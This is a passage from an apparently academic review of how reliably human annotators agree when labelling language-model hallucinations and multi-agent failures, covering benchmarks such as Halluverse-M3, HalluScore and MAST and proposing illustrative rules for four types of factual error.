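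Halluverse-M3 also lacks mixed cases. Each item contains exactly one inserted claim, and the definitions are meant to make the three types mutually exclusive. Real answers can contain several errors. In the Arabic corpus of Bekhouche and colleagues, 396 of the 1,789 wrong answers (22.1%) contain more than one.

This design leaves out the hard part of classifying the chief executive answer. If the original sentence names B as chief executive and the edited version names A, two annotators would agree that the edit is an entity error. They would not have to consider whether A is an outdated fact or a misreading of the press release, because the pair includes neither a date nor a press release.

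Halluverse-M3 and HalluVerse25 classify the same edit differently. Halluverse-M3 represents a claim as a predicate that links entities, with optional attributes such as dates and quantities. An entity error changes at least one entity and leaves the predicate and attributes unchanged. A relation error keeps the entities but changes the predicate or an attribute, and a sentence error has no counterpart in the original. Changing someone's birth year from 1990 to 1995 is therefore a relation error, but the HalluVerse25 protocol uses that edit as its first example of an entity error. Annotators could probably learn either convention and apply it consistently, so a high kappa would not show which one is better.

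### The disagreement that remains

The annotators appear to have disagreed on nearly one pair in five, even though this design removes much of the usual difficulty and they could see the original sentence. GPT-4 worked from 324 English biographies, which makes about 1,620 sentences at five per biography. The final English dataset has 1,310, so the annotators apparently gave the label 0 to about 310. The published results for GPT-4o imply that those 1,310 consist of about 545 entity errors, 259 relation errors and 506 sentence errors. If both annotators used the labels at roughly these rates, a kappa of 0.748 corresponds to raw agreement of about 82%.

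Some of these disagreements may have been about grammar, since the figure includes the label 0. Others probably came from the definitions. The protocol assigns 0 to a sentence in which John Doe runs "with President" instead of "for President", but the paper presents a very similar change, in the example about Japan, as a relation error. The protocol also treats a change from a Science Award in 2018 to an Academy Award for acting in 2019 as a sentence error, though an annotator could reasonably see two entity errors, a wrong award and a wrong date.

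GPT-4o had trouble with the same distinction. Abdaljalil and colleagues gave it the English pairs with definitions and examples, and it chose the right type for 99% of entity errors and 95% of relation errors but only 52% of sentence errors. It mislabeled most of the remaining sentence errors as entity errors. The paper doesn't report agreement separately for each type, so it is unclear whether the human annotators also disagreed on that distinction.

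### Whether inserted errors resemble real ones

Inserted errors can be much more blatant than natural ones. For example, a current model is unlikely to write on its own that someone from the seventh century won a Nobel Prize. Inserted errors also reflect the instructions given to the model that inserted them. Belikova and Rykov argue that the way researchers build a benchmark determines which errors it contains and which clues a detector can use. A detector's score therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the detector.

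*HalOmi* (2023) compared methods for detecting machine translation errors, using both natural translations and translations from a model that the researchers had deliberately disturbed. Conclusions drawn from the disturbed model would probably not hold for natural translations.

*HalluPeer* (2026), however, provides some evidence that inserted errors have something in common with real ones. Its detector was trained only on errors inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested on 1,161 real reviews in which the researchers had found 20 genuine errors. The detector caught all 20, but it also had a false positive rate of 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms, roughly a dozen for every genuine error.

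Both studies concern automatic detection, so they are only indirect evidence about how people sort errors into types. A direct test would have the same annotators classify inserted and natural errors using the same definitions.

### Annotators who had the answers

The highest agreement figures come from real errors. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect false answers in Arabic. For one of its datasets, two annotators labelled the answers that 17 models gave to 827 questions. Kappa, calculated separately for each model, ranged from 0.940 to 0.977.

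Skewed labels do not explain this agreement. A kappa of 0.94 on a yes-or-no label means the annotators disagreed on at most about 3% of a model's answers, or 25 out of 827, and the share of answers with factual hallucinations ranged from 25% for GPT-5 to 85% for the Arabic model Noon.

But the annotators had a verified answer and supporting evidence for every question. One question was when the Syrian poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model answered 1945. The verified answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus that year, which makes it obvious that the model accepted a false premise. An annotator without the verified answer might look up the year, find that it was right and mark the model's answer correct.

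Alansari and Luqman (2026) had also removed many questions that people could have disagreed about. For *HalluScore*, they started with 1,500 questions and excluded those that were ambiguous, asked for opinions, lacked solid references or had conflicting answers in reliable sources. They dropped law because it varies between countries, which could have made the labels less consistent. They also told the models to answer briefly, and the reference answers average 3.4 words. These choices are sensible for a benchmark that compares models, but they make its kappas a poor guide to agreement on long answers about disputed subjects such as law.

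Under the annotators' rules, a wrong answer is a hallucination if it is stated as fact and only an error if it expresses uncertainty. This is easy to apply to "I don't know", but the rules also count phrases such as "many people believe" as a sign of factual hallucination. A wrong answer such as "Many people believe it was 1851, but I'm not sure" would fit both categories. The request for short answers presumably kept such cases rare.

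The kappas appear to measure agreement only on whether an answer was hallucinated. The annotators also separated factual hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations, which in this dataset are mostly misinterpretations of the question. For 14 of the 17 models, fewer than 4% of answers were faithfulness hallucinations. None of the labels distinguishes an outdated fact from a fabrication.

The competition gives some idea of how much a supplied answer helps, though it tested programs, not people. The programs judged answers twice, once with only the question and once with six candidate answers, one of them correct. Their scores covered both detecting errors and choosing the right candidate. Seeing the candidates before judging raised the average score from about 73 to 77 out of 100 on Islamic knowledge and from about 68 to 79 on general knowledge. A verified answer probably helps a person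 more, because the programs still had to work out which candidate was right.

### What easy designs are good for

Easy designs can show whether annotators understand the definitions at all. If two people can't tell an entity error from a relation error when they can see the original sentence, there is little point in asking them to do so in a long answer. Clear written cases serve the same purpose in psychiatry, where doctors who disagreed about schizophrenia still mostly recognised typical depression. The kappas of 0.72 to 0.83 for inserted errors are respectable evidence that native speakers can learn three definitions from a short training session and a written protocol.

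Inserted errors also let researchers measure accuracy as well as agreement. Two annotators may agree because they share a misunderstanding, and researchers can check for this by comparing the annotators' labels with the type of error GPT-4 was told to insert. HalluVerse25 and Halluverse-M3 report only how often the annotators agreed with each other. Adding the comparison would take little extra work, although GPT-4 may not always have inserted the type it was asked for.

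Researchers could also insert difficult errors, such as 50 versions of the chief executive case with different companies and documents, and see which label annotators choose when several fit. They could then give the same annotators a harder version of the task, with the source but no corrected sentence, and finally ordinary model answers. A sharp fall in agreement at one of these steps would help researchers identify what makes the task hard, which they can't do with a single kappa from the easiest version.

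### Evaluations that report no agreement

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024 at major conferences and in journals on language processing. Of these, 27 gave no agreement figure, 20 reported high agreement, 15 medium and two low.

Two low results out of 37 seems too few for a task that other researchers have found difficult. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers who found poor agreement may have chosen to leave it out, and that peer review may discourage them from reporting it. If that happened often, the published figures would overstate how well people agree.

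The survey is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it. Eight of the 27 evaluations that reported no agreement figure may have had no agreement to measure. One had a single annotator, and seven did not state how many they had. If the other 19 had all found low agreement, the total with low agreement would be 21 out of 56, or 38%. If they resembled the evaluations that did report a figure, only one of the 19 would have low agreement, and the overall share would be about 5%.

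Many researchers also leave out details that they have little reason to hide. In the same survey, 34 evaluations did not describe the annotation interface, and 41 did not describe any quality checks. Agreement figures were missing less often than descriptions of the interface, which suggests that embarrassment is not the main reason for omitting them. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across the wider field in *Who Annotates in NLP?*. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers often omitted agreement values, especially when they evaluated models, but they also often left out annotators' training, pay and language skills.

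The survey of hallucination studies also lacks an agreement figure, but for an innocent reason. One researcher read each paper, and two of the team later rechecked all the entries, but they openly state that they did not measure agreement because the work took too long. Agreement might well have been imperfect, since Kunilovskaya and colleagues measured an alpha of only 0.585 between people who recorded similar details from papers. The survey's counts are therefore approximate. One of its charts shows 20 evaluations without information on agreement metrics, while the text gives 27 without a figure. Perhaps seven evaluations named a statistic but not its value, which would be more suspicious than not mentioning agreement at all, or perhaps the two counts are inconsistent.

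The shortage of low figures also depends on what counts as low. Schmidtová and colleagues sorted the results into bands themselves, using what they call commonly considered thresholds. Common scales differ widely, so a survey using a stricter one could have found many more low results among the same 37.

Researchers can also raise agreement before they measure it, without hiding anything. If annotators disagree in a pilot, researchers may rewrite the instructions or drop the difficult material. HalluScore, for example, reports removing law, and FaithBench reports removing sports passages. Better instructions are a real improvement, but dropping difficult material makes the published figure less representative of ordinary use. A survey of published papers also misses studies that researchers abandoned because annotators could not agree.

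Reported figures can also mislead. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Most managed annotation quality well or very well, but the researchers judged 30% subpar and found that errors in using agreement statistics were common. Low agreement can also be hard to recognize from published figures, as with HalluScope's approval rates.

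Even complete reporting would have shown little about error types. Schmidtová and colleagues classified only 20 of the papers as using several classes of hallucination, and some of those classes were levels of severity. Guidelines were available for 46 evaluations, but only six included examples. Without examples, a reader who sees "high agreement" often cannot tell whether annotators separated difficult categories or only obvious ones.

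Some of the missing figures may be recoverable, because twenty of the surveyed papers released annotation data. Where the data include each annotator's original labels, anyone could calculate the agreement the paper left out and compare it with the figures other papers reported. Much lower recovered values would be good evidence of selective reporting. For now, it is reasonable to suspect that published figures somewhat overstate typical agreement, but not to assume that every missing figure is low.

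## Experiments that changed definitions or annotation procedure

Annotators may disagree about model errors because of flaws in their instructions. If so, better instructions should raise agreement, as psychiatrists hoped operational criteria would do for diagnosis. Testing this requires comparing agreement across two sets of rules, two procedures or two rounds of labelling. Researchers have made a few such comparisons, but most changed several things at once.

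### Correcting answers instead of marking them

Mu-SHROOM, the collection in which annotators' marks overlapped so little, comes from a 2025 competition to detect false text in 14 languages. Its creators chose 200 Wikipedia pages, wrote a question about each and had language models answer without seeing the page. They kept fluent, relevant answers that seemed to contain errors. Annotators then checked these answers against Wikipedia and highlighted the false words. Some of the final labels are odd, such as one in a Chinese answer that covers only the first two of the three characters in the word for "producer".

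Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, tried another procedure on 150 of the Chinese answers. Participants rewrote each answer to make it true, changing as little as possible, while a word processor tracked their edits. The researchers treated deleted text as text the participant considered false. Forty people corrected 15 answers each, half using Google to check facts and half using GPT-4o with web search. Each answer received four corrections, two with each tool.

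The researchers measured agreement by calculating the share of annotator pairs who treated each token the same way, then averaging the results. Agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for highlighting. Annotators also found more errors by rewriting, as the table shows.

| Share of annotators required to count a token as false | Tokens per answer, highlighting | Tokens per answer, rewriting |
|---|---|---|
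| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because up to six people highlighted each answer but only four rewrote it. Six people are less likely to be unanimous than four, even if they are equally careful.

The 0.462 agreement on highlighting is very low. Coin tosses would have given about 0.5, and the lowest possible value with six annotators is 0.40. Annotators must have differed widely in how much they highlighted, with some marking most of an answer and others only a few words. Almost any shared rule about how much to highlight would have raised agreement.

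Neither figure corrects for chance agreement, which can be high because rewriting removes a lot of text. The 0.756 figure would correspond to a kappa of about 0.51 if participants deleted half of the tokens, but only about 0.24 if they deleted 80%.

Counting deletions as errors also overstates the number of errors. When asked about David Sandberg's first film as a director, a model answered *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and added that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. That sentence was true of *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, and the participant removed it only because it no longer belonged in the answer, but the method counts it as false.

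A larger weakness of the comparison with highlighting is that nobody assigned people at random to highlight or rewrite. The highlighted labels came from the original Mu-SHROOM annotators, while the people who rewrote answers had better search tools and were mostly young and from computer science. Both groups worked on the same answers, so easier material can't explain the gain, but differences in the people or their tools might.

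Within the rewriting group, participants took about an hour with either tool. Those using Google deleted slightly more text, but the difference was well within chance, and with 20 people per tool the experiment could have missed a 20% difference. People from outside computer science deleted about 25% more than those from within it (*p* = 0.035), the opposite of what Liu, Chen and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that these participants, mostly from the humanities, knew more about the history and art in many of the questions. That explanation is plausible, but the result is modest and comes from one of several tests.

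The researchers also compared 59 open-ended questions, such as one about the history of America, with 91 that have a definite answer. Participants inserted more text when they corrected answers to open-ended questions, but they did not delete significantly more. Agreement did not differ significantly between the two types of question.

Nobody in this experiment assigned error types. Rewriting could help with that task by identifying which words are wrong and what should replace them, but it would not identify the type of error. In the chief executive case, every participant would change A to B, whether they thought the model had given an outdated fact or misread the press release.

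### Revising definitions between rounds

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) revised their failure categories in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a study of systems in which several language model agents work on a task together. Their taxonomy, MAST, lists 14 ways these systems can fail, such as by repeating a finished step or stopping too early.

Three annotators independently labelled five traces (complete logs of a system's work) using a draft of the taxonomy. Their average kappa was 0.24. They then discussed their disagreements and rewrote definitions, split some failure modes, merged others, and added or deleted modes until they agreed about all five traces. Kappa was then 0.92 on five new traces, 0.84 on another five, and 0.79 on agent systems not used to develop the taxonomy.

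The MAST annotators had to apply their revised definitions to new traces that they had not discussed, which is a strength of the study. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding which agent caused a failure, reports an alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step. Its annotators reached unanimity after they had discussed those same traces.

The rise in kappa from 0.24 is too large to be luck, even with a sample of only five traces. Five traces and 14 failure modes give each annotator 70 yes-or-no decisions. If about a fifth of the answers are yes, two annotators would disagree on about 17 decisions at a kappa of 0.24, about four at 0.84 and about two at 0.92. The drop from 0.92 to 0.84 is therefore unimportant, because it amounts to about two more disagreements.

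The harder problem is that the same three people wrote the new definitions and tested them. Suppose they decided during the discussion that an agent repeats a step when it asks the same question in different words, but left this out of the written definition. They would agree about such cases in the next round, while a newcomer with only the written definition might not. Each round also used different traces, so the later ones may have been easier.

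In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) consolidated MAST's most common failure modes into four categories. Three annotators with software backgrounds practised on examples, then independently applied the categories to 536 failures. Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 for the main category of each failure and 0.57 for the exact set of categories. The 0.62 needs some caution because, together with the reported raw agreement of 89.9%, it implies that one category accounted for at least 73% of the annotators' main-category choices, yet no category exceeds 38% in the final labels.

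These values are well below the 0.79 to 0.92 for MAST. MAST's annotators may have agreed more because they relied partly on unwritten understandings, but the tasks, categories and agreement statistic also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the annotators alone.

Annotators agreed least on repeated or stalled progress, with a kappa of 0.37, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 for the other three categories. A fourth annotator who reviewed every case added 123 category labels that none of the first three had given, and 86 were for this category. Luan and colleagues cite this as the reason for an explicit rule about what counts as stalled progress. Only another round of independent labelling would show whether the rule works.

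Definitions refined on one set of failures may also leave out others. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) applied MAST to failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The researchers judged that 39 of a random sample of 50 did not fit any MAST category. Many of these failures arose while people were building or maintaining software, which MAST was not designed for. A high kappa on the original kind of trace does not measure how consistently people would label the failures that don't fit.

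MAST's method applies to factual errors better than its numbers do. Annotators can see a repeated step in the log, but they can't recognise an outdated fact without knowing what used to be true. Agent logs are also much longer than most answers, which makes it easier to overlook something. But some of MAST's distinctions resemble the difficult ones among factual errors. An agent that lost part of the conversation may behave identically to one that ignored another agent's message, much as in the chief executive case. If the MAST annotators learned to separate such cases from the log alone, they must have relied partly on convention.

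### Other reasons agreement rises

Agreement can go up between rounds even when the rules stay the same. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people completed several labelling tasks and then revised either their own answers or someone else's. Alpha rose from 0.819 to 0.892 for film ratings and from 0.685 to 0.731 for a question-answering task. These gains are much smaller than MAST's and came from a second look at the same items, but a similar effect may explain part of any improvement attributed entirely to new definitions.

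Feedback can also help. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven reviewers each labelled about 400 items in each of two rounds, with calibration in between. Six of them matched the reference labels more often in the second round, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh did slightly worse, and the researchers dropped that reviewer from the final panel. The average match rate for all seven rose from 73.6% to 77.4%. Without the dropped reviewer, the second-round average was 78.8%. The study had no comparison group that did two rounds without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from calibration and how much from practice.

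Removing annotators can raise agreement without making the task clearer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark whose developers dropped several annotators after the first round, based on a statistical model that estimates each person's accuracy from everyone's labels. This is a sensible way to get cleaner data, but it may also remove people who read ambiguous instructions in a different, equally reasonable way.

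Researchers often credit better guidelines when agreement rises. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports that alpha for ratings of model-written summaries rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between two rounds, and attributes the improvement on one criterion, relevance, to more comprehensive guidelines. That may be right, but no comparison group used the old guidelines in the second round.

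Standard practice creates this problem. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) advises researchers to revise their guidelines after a first round, have the same experts annotate again, and repeat until agreement is satisfactory. This is a good way to produce a consistent dataset but a poor test of the guidelines. Researchers who stop at the first satisfactory value will also sometimes stop because the sample happened to produce high agreement.

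Revised guidelines do not always lead to high agreement. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), 17 annotators marked unsupported text in a pilot, and the researchers then rewrote the guidelines to address common errors and disagreements. Three annotators labelled the full dataset. Their kappa for whether a response contained an error was between 0.39 and 0.55 across three tasks. Without a kappa from the pilot, we cannot tell whether the revision helped.

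In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), three annotators first described in their own words what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates between models, then labelled the same debates using a taxonomy. With the taxonomy, their sets of labels overlapped by 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for finer ones (shared labels divided by all labels used). The researchers mapped the earlier descriptions to the taxonomy but gave no agreement figure for them, so agreement with and without the taxonomy can't be compared.

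There is little evidence on whether experts agree with each other more than non-experts do. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared academic and industrial reviewers of agent errors. The academic reviewers agreed with a language model's verdict 64.9% of the time, and the industrial reviewers agreed with it 59.7% of the time. These figures don't measure how often the reviewers agreed with each other, and neither group consisted of untrained crowd workers.

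*Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) compared outsiders' labels with those of the researchers who wrote the rules. After the researchers had labelled model summaries of controversial topics, ten hired outsiders relabelled 274 of them, with five outsiders per summary and the source arguments supplied. The outsiders' majority verdict matched the researchers' labels 90% of the time for unsupported content and 94% for omissions. The outsiders agreed less with one another, with alphas of 0.60 and 0.73 for the two error types. A majority of five can reproduce the researchers' labels fairly well even when individual annotators often disagree.

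### A randomised test of detailed guidelines

The best evidence that written rules cause agreement comes from a study of hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group judged whether they personally found each post hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third made the same judgment as the second, but with only a short definition.

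Kappa was 0.78 for annotators given the detailed guidelines, 0.20 for those using personal judgement and 0.15 for those given the short definition. All groups labelled the same posts and had no earlier round in which to learn each other's habits, so neither easier posts nor familiarity can explain the difference. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 0.7 in every group, so skewed labels don't explain it either.

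The failure of the short definition suggests that many taxonomies of model errors may also be too brief, since they define each type in a sentence or two. But detailed rules may help less with factual errors than with hate speech. People can disagree about whether a post is hateful because they have different values, and they can follow a rule that requires them to set those values aside. Rules can also establish which error type takes priority when types overlap, but they can't help an annotator who never found the sentence that contradicts the answer.

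### How to test rules for error types

Nobody has run such an experiment on the four types of factual error or on DSM-III. A good test would use new annotators and unseen model outputs, and assign the old or new rules at random.

Suppose a team labels a first set of errors with a kappa of 0.30, revises its definitions and then reaches 0.80 on a second set. The apparent gain is 0.50. The researchers could then recruit newcomers who have never spoken to the team. These invented results show how the comparison would work:

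| Annotators | Rules | Outputs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | Old | First set | 0.30 |
| Newcomers | Old | First set | 0.30 |
| Newcomers | Old | Unseen set | 0.40 |
| Newcomers | New | Unseen set | 0.60 |
| Original team | New | Unseen set | 0.80 |

Newcomers using the old rules have a kappa 0.10 higher on the unseen set, so those outputs are easier. On the same outputs, the new rules raise kappa by 0.20. The remaining 0.20 is the original team's advantage over newcomers with the same rules, and it comes from shared habits and extra practice. Kappas don't strictly add up like this, but the comparison would show which cause matters most. Another laboratory that downloaded the guidelines would gain only the 0.20 from the new rules.

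All newcomers should work separately, with the same amount of training and the same reference documents. Otherwise the new rules might seem better only because people spent longer studying them. None of these experiments compares a list of definitions with a decision tree, a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions, so another randomly chosen group could receive the new rules as a decision tree.

The sample should be much larger than five. With 200 errors spread evenly over four types, the margin of error for a kappa near 0.5 between two annotators is about ±0.09, small enough to detect a difference of 0.20. Each group would also need several annotators, because one unusually careful pair could make either set of rules look good. The researchers should choose the unseen outputs before they revise the rules, and include enough errors that each fit several types.

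Annotators could also note which rule they applied to each error. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes this for annotation in general and points out that the link between a rule and a label is normally lost. Two annotators might both choose "context misreading", one because the answer contradicts the release and the other because a rule ranks that label above "outdated fact". Their agreement would then depend partly on the ranking. The notes would not be fully trustworthy, since annotators may pick a label first and then look for a rule to justify it. Asking for the rule before showing the labels would make that harder.

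## Rules an annotator could follow for each category

Researchers have written parts of the rules that an experiment on the four error types would need. Citation checkers specify when a reference counts as invented, legal researchers have defined misgrounding, and some benchmarks define what counts as contradicting a text. The table combines such definitions into one illustrative set of rules, modelled loosely on the Feighner and DSM-III criteria. Nobody has tested whether annotators who followed these rules would agree with each other.

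| Category | What the annotator needs | Use the label if | Do not use it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A fixed list of places to search, and a log of the searches | Every search fails and at least one stated detail is demonstrably false | A real person, event or source is recognisable behind the mistakes |
| Misgrounding | The full text of the cited source | The source exists but neither states the claim nor implies it, even with common knowledge added | The answer cites nothing for the claim, or the source does not exist |
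| Context misreading | The exact text the model received | The claim contradicts or distorts that text | The text is merely silent, or the relevant passage never reached the model |
| Outdated fact | The date of the question, and a dated source for the change | The claim was once true, stopped being true before the question, and the answer presents it as current | The claim was never true, or the answer gives the date to which it applies |

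Some errors, such as a wrong birth year, fit none of the four categories. Without a fifth label for these errors, annotators would put them in whichever category seemed closest.

Careful rules may not be enough to make sorting reliable. *HAD* (2025), a paper that introduces a set of error-detection models, includes extra criteria to separate error types that people easily confuse. The team inserted errors into 1,240 test items, and two of the researchers judged whether each item met both the definition of its intended type and the extra criteria. They agreed on 80.56% of the items, and 66.37% passed. Assuming an item passed only when both accepted it, kappa was about 0.47.

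### Fabrication

An annotator can conclude that a paper or person does not exist only by searching and finding nothing, so the label depends on where and how hard the annotator looked. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five tools that check references automatically. The tools often gave useful warnings, but they were limited by database coverage, incomplete records and inconsistent results.

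Published procedures also differ on what a failed search means. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for people who mark student dissertations, flags a reference immediately if its DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) does not resolve. *MagTrace* (2026), which checked citations in model answers about magnetism research, tests the DOI separately from whether the paper exists, so it does not count a real paper with a mistyped DOI as fabricated. It looks up titles in two indexes, Crossref and then OpenAlex, because Crossref covers older work poorly. An annotator who stopped after Crossref would probably label some genuine older papers as fabricated.

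The second condition in the table, a demonstrably false detail, comes from *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers. An automatic search found no title match for 239 references in one set, but the researchers treated these only as candidates. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and it contained bibliographic details they could show were fabricated. For instance, the cited pages of a real journal might hold a different article. This rule helps prevent annotators from calling a real paper hallucinated because the indexes omit it. However, it can miss vague fabrications, such as a claim credited to "a Harvard study", because they give the annotator almost nothing to disprove.

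A search result for a case name does not prove that a court decided the case, because legal databases now have ways of representing hallucinated authorities, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes.

The hardest citations to classify are those that could be either an invented source or a garbled real one. Of the 589 distinct citations in the *MagTrace* experiment, 41 had only a title, and the closest match in the indexes was not similar enough to accept or different enough to reject. The researchers left these out of the scoring. *CiteCheck* (2026), a citation checker, labels a citation a "major" hallucination if no real work could plausibly be the one intended. If one could, wrong authors or a wrong year make the citation a "minor" hallucination. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, puts any citation with errors in two or more fields into a compound category,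 which it calls the most severe form of citation fabrication. A real title with the wrong authors and the wrong journal could therefore be minor under *CiteCheck* and in the most severe category under *CiteAudit*.

Annotators can also disagree about whether the user or the model introduced something nonexistent. Magesh and colleagues asked the legal tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool credited Wilgarten with *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. One annotator could call this a fabrication, because the answer attributes an opinion to a nonexistent judge. Another could say that the user invented the judge and that the tool's own mistake was misgrounding.

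### Misgrounding

An annotator who checks for misgrounding needs the whole source. *MagTrace* judges whether a paper supports a claim from the abstract alone. This is practical for hundreds of citations, but a claim that appears only in the body of the paper may look unsupported. If the record has no abstract, *MagTrace* doesn't judge support but still gives the citation credit for existing.

Even when an annotator has the whole source, it can support some claims more fully than others. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, gave four commercial AI systems a short report on a fictional company, Acme, and asked what its revenue was. The report stated that total revenue had reached $847.2 million. One system repeated the figure, another quoted it with some of the surrounding words, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth paraphrased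 the sentence and dropped "total". All four answers are supported in the ordinary sense, but the fourth relies on the assumption that the user meant total revenue, which a reader might not share.

The rule in the table lets annotators use common knowledge to connect a source to a claim. In another of the paper's examples, a source states that a cat sat on a mat, and "an animal sat on the mat" follows if the reader knows that cats are animals. The rule fails when the connection itself requires a judgement. Suppose a model writes that Acme is doing well and cites the report's figures for revenue growth. One careful annotator may accept growth as enough support, while another may want to see profits first. Sarkar and colleagues note that almost any inference can be described as resting on an unstated premise, so a category for assumption-based support could cover nearly everything. They propose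 separate labels for quotation, paraphrase, deduction and other kinds of support, and a study to measure whether annotators can tell them apart, but they have not run the study.

*Beyond Final Answers* reports a related difficulty with agents' errors. Kappa between a model judge and human annotators was at least 0.595 for error types that could be checked against nearby evidence, but at most 0.211 for those that required reasoning across several steps. The researchers attribute the low values to real ambiguity, because two qualified reviewers may legitimately disagree about whether a claim is a fabrication or an incorrect inference. That is plausible, but comparing a model with people can't show how often people disagree with each other.

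Legal answers need an additional test of whether the cited source applies in the relevant jurisdiction. Magesh and colleagues count a citation as misgrounded if the source does not apply there, even when it states exactly what the answer claims. Computer scientists would usually call the same citation grounded, so guidelines for legal answers would have to say which meaning they use.

### Context misreading

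Published definitions disagree about whether adding information to a text counts as an error. *HALO* (2023), an early classification of model errors, defines context inconsistency as output that does not align with the user's context, which could cover additions as well as contradictions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a narrower rule for factual errors, under which a phrase that is missing from the reference text but verifiably true is not a hallucination. Two annotators independently labelled 300 answers using that protocol and reached a kappa of 0.808, but they were judging only whether an answer was hallucinated.

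Excluding additions matters more for some models than for others. In *HALoGEN*, a benchmark covering 14 language models, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements from summaries by the better-performing models. They attributed 83% to mishandling the supplied text and 17% to adding outside facts. In a separate sample of 50 from OLMo 7B, a small open model, additions made up 46%. The researchers discarded statements whose relation to the text was ambiguous, so these shares leave out the cases most likely to divide annotators.

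The annotator must also see the exact text the model received. Many tools search a database and pass only selected passages to the model. Suppose a press release names a new chief executive in its second half, but the tool passes along only the first half. If the model then names the old chief executive, it hasn't contradicted anything it received, but an annotator with the full release would wrongly label the answer a context misreading. Vendors of closed tools publish little about how passages are selected, so the annotator will often have to record that the label can't be determined.

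Annotators can still disagree when they have the exact text. Suppose the release announces in its first paragraph that B is now chief executive, but the standard company description at the bottom still names A. A model that names A contradicts the announcement but repeats the description. One annotator may say any competent reader would follow the announcement, while another may say the text supports both answers. The guidelines could require following the text's main message, but annotators would then have to agree on what that message is.

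### Outdated fact

To apply this label, an annotator needs evidence of when the claim was true and when it stopped being true. Without evidence that the claim was once true, any error about the present could qualify. The exclusion for claims that state a date keeps annotators from applying the label to answers such as "as of 2023, Sweden had not joined NATO", which remains true.

The date of change is when the claim stopped being true, even if the source cited for it is still valid. Lexis+ AI, like Thomson Reuters's tool, relied on the abandoned "undue burden" standard, but it linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a case that no court had overturned. The standard came from that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which had been overruled. An annotator who checked only whether the cited case was still valid would have missed the error.

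The Arabic corpus of Bekhouche and colleagues includes an error on the boundary between an outdated fact and a claim that was never true. Asked which city was the Capital of Arab Culture for 2024, a model answered Setif, in Algeria. The correct answer is Tripoli, in Lebanon, but according to the corpus Setif held the title in 2007. The corpus labels this a date or temporal error. One annotator could call it an outdated fact because Setif once held the title. Another could object that the claim was never true because Setif was never the capital for 2024.

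If annotators applied the objection everywhere, they would abolish the category, because adding the date turns "A is chief executive" into "A is chief executive in December 2026", which was never true either. A workable rule might be to leave the date out when the question is about the present and include it when the question names a year. But a question about 2024 asked during 2024 meets both conditions, so this rule doesn't settle it.

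### HALoGEN's division by training data

The rules so far compare an answer with documents or the world. Ravichander and colleagues also tried to sort errors by their origin in the text on which a model was trained:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** a false statement was in the training data, or a true one that the model took out of context.
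- **Type C:** the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one, and the model overgeneralised. The researchers call this fabrication.

Types A and B can occur together. For example, training data may include both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy sites that he was born in Kenya.

To apply the scheme, the researchers searched large text collections for traces of each error. One test covered the colleges US senators attended. An error was Type A if the collection included a Wikipedia article with the correct college. It was Type B if the wrong college appeared alongside the senator's name and a sample of ten documents supported the false claim. It was Type C if the name appeared with neither college. For the Llama models, the correct college was often in the collection.

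Another test used meetings between historical figures whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Type B required only that both names appear in one document, even if the document did not mention a meeting. Type A required each person's dates of birth and death to appear in a document with that person's name. The names rarely appeared together, so the invented meetings probably had little direct basis in the data. But the definition of Type B was looser than in the senator test, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

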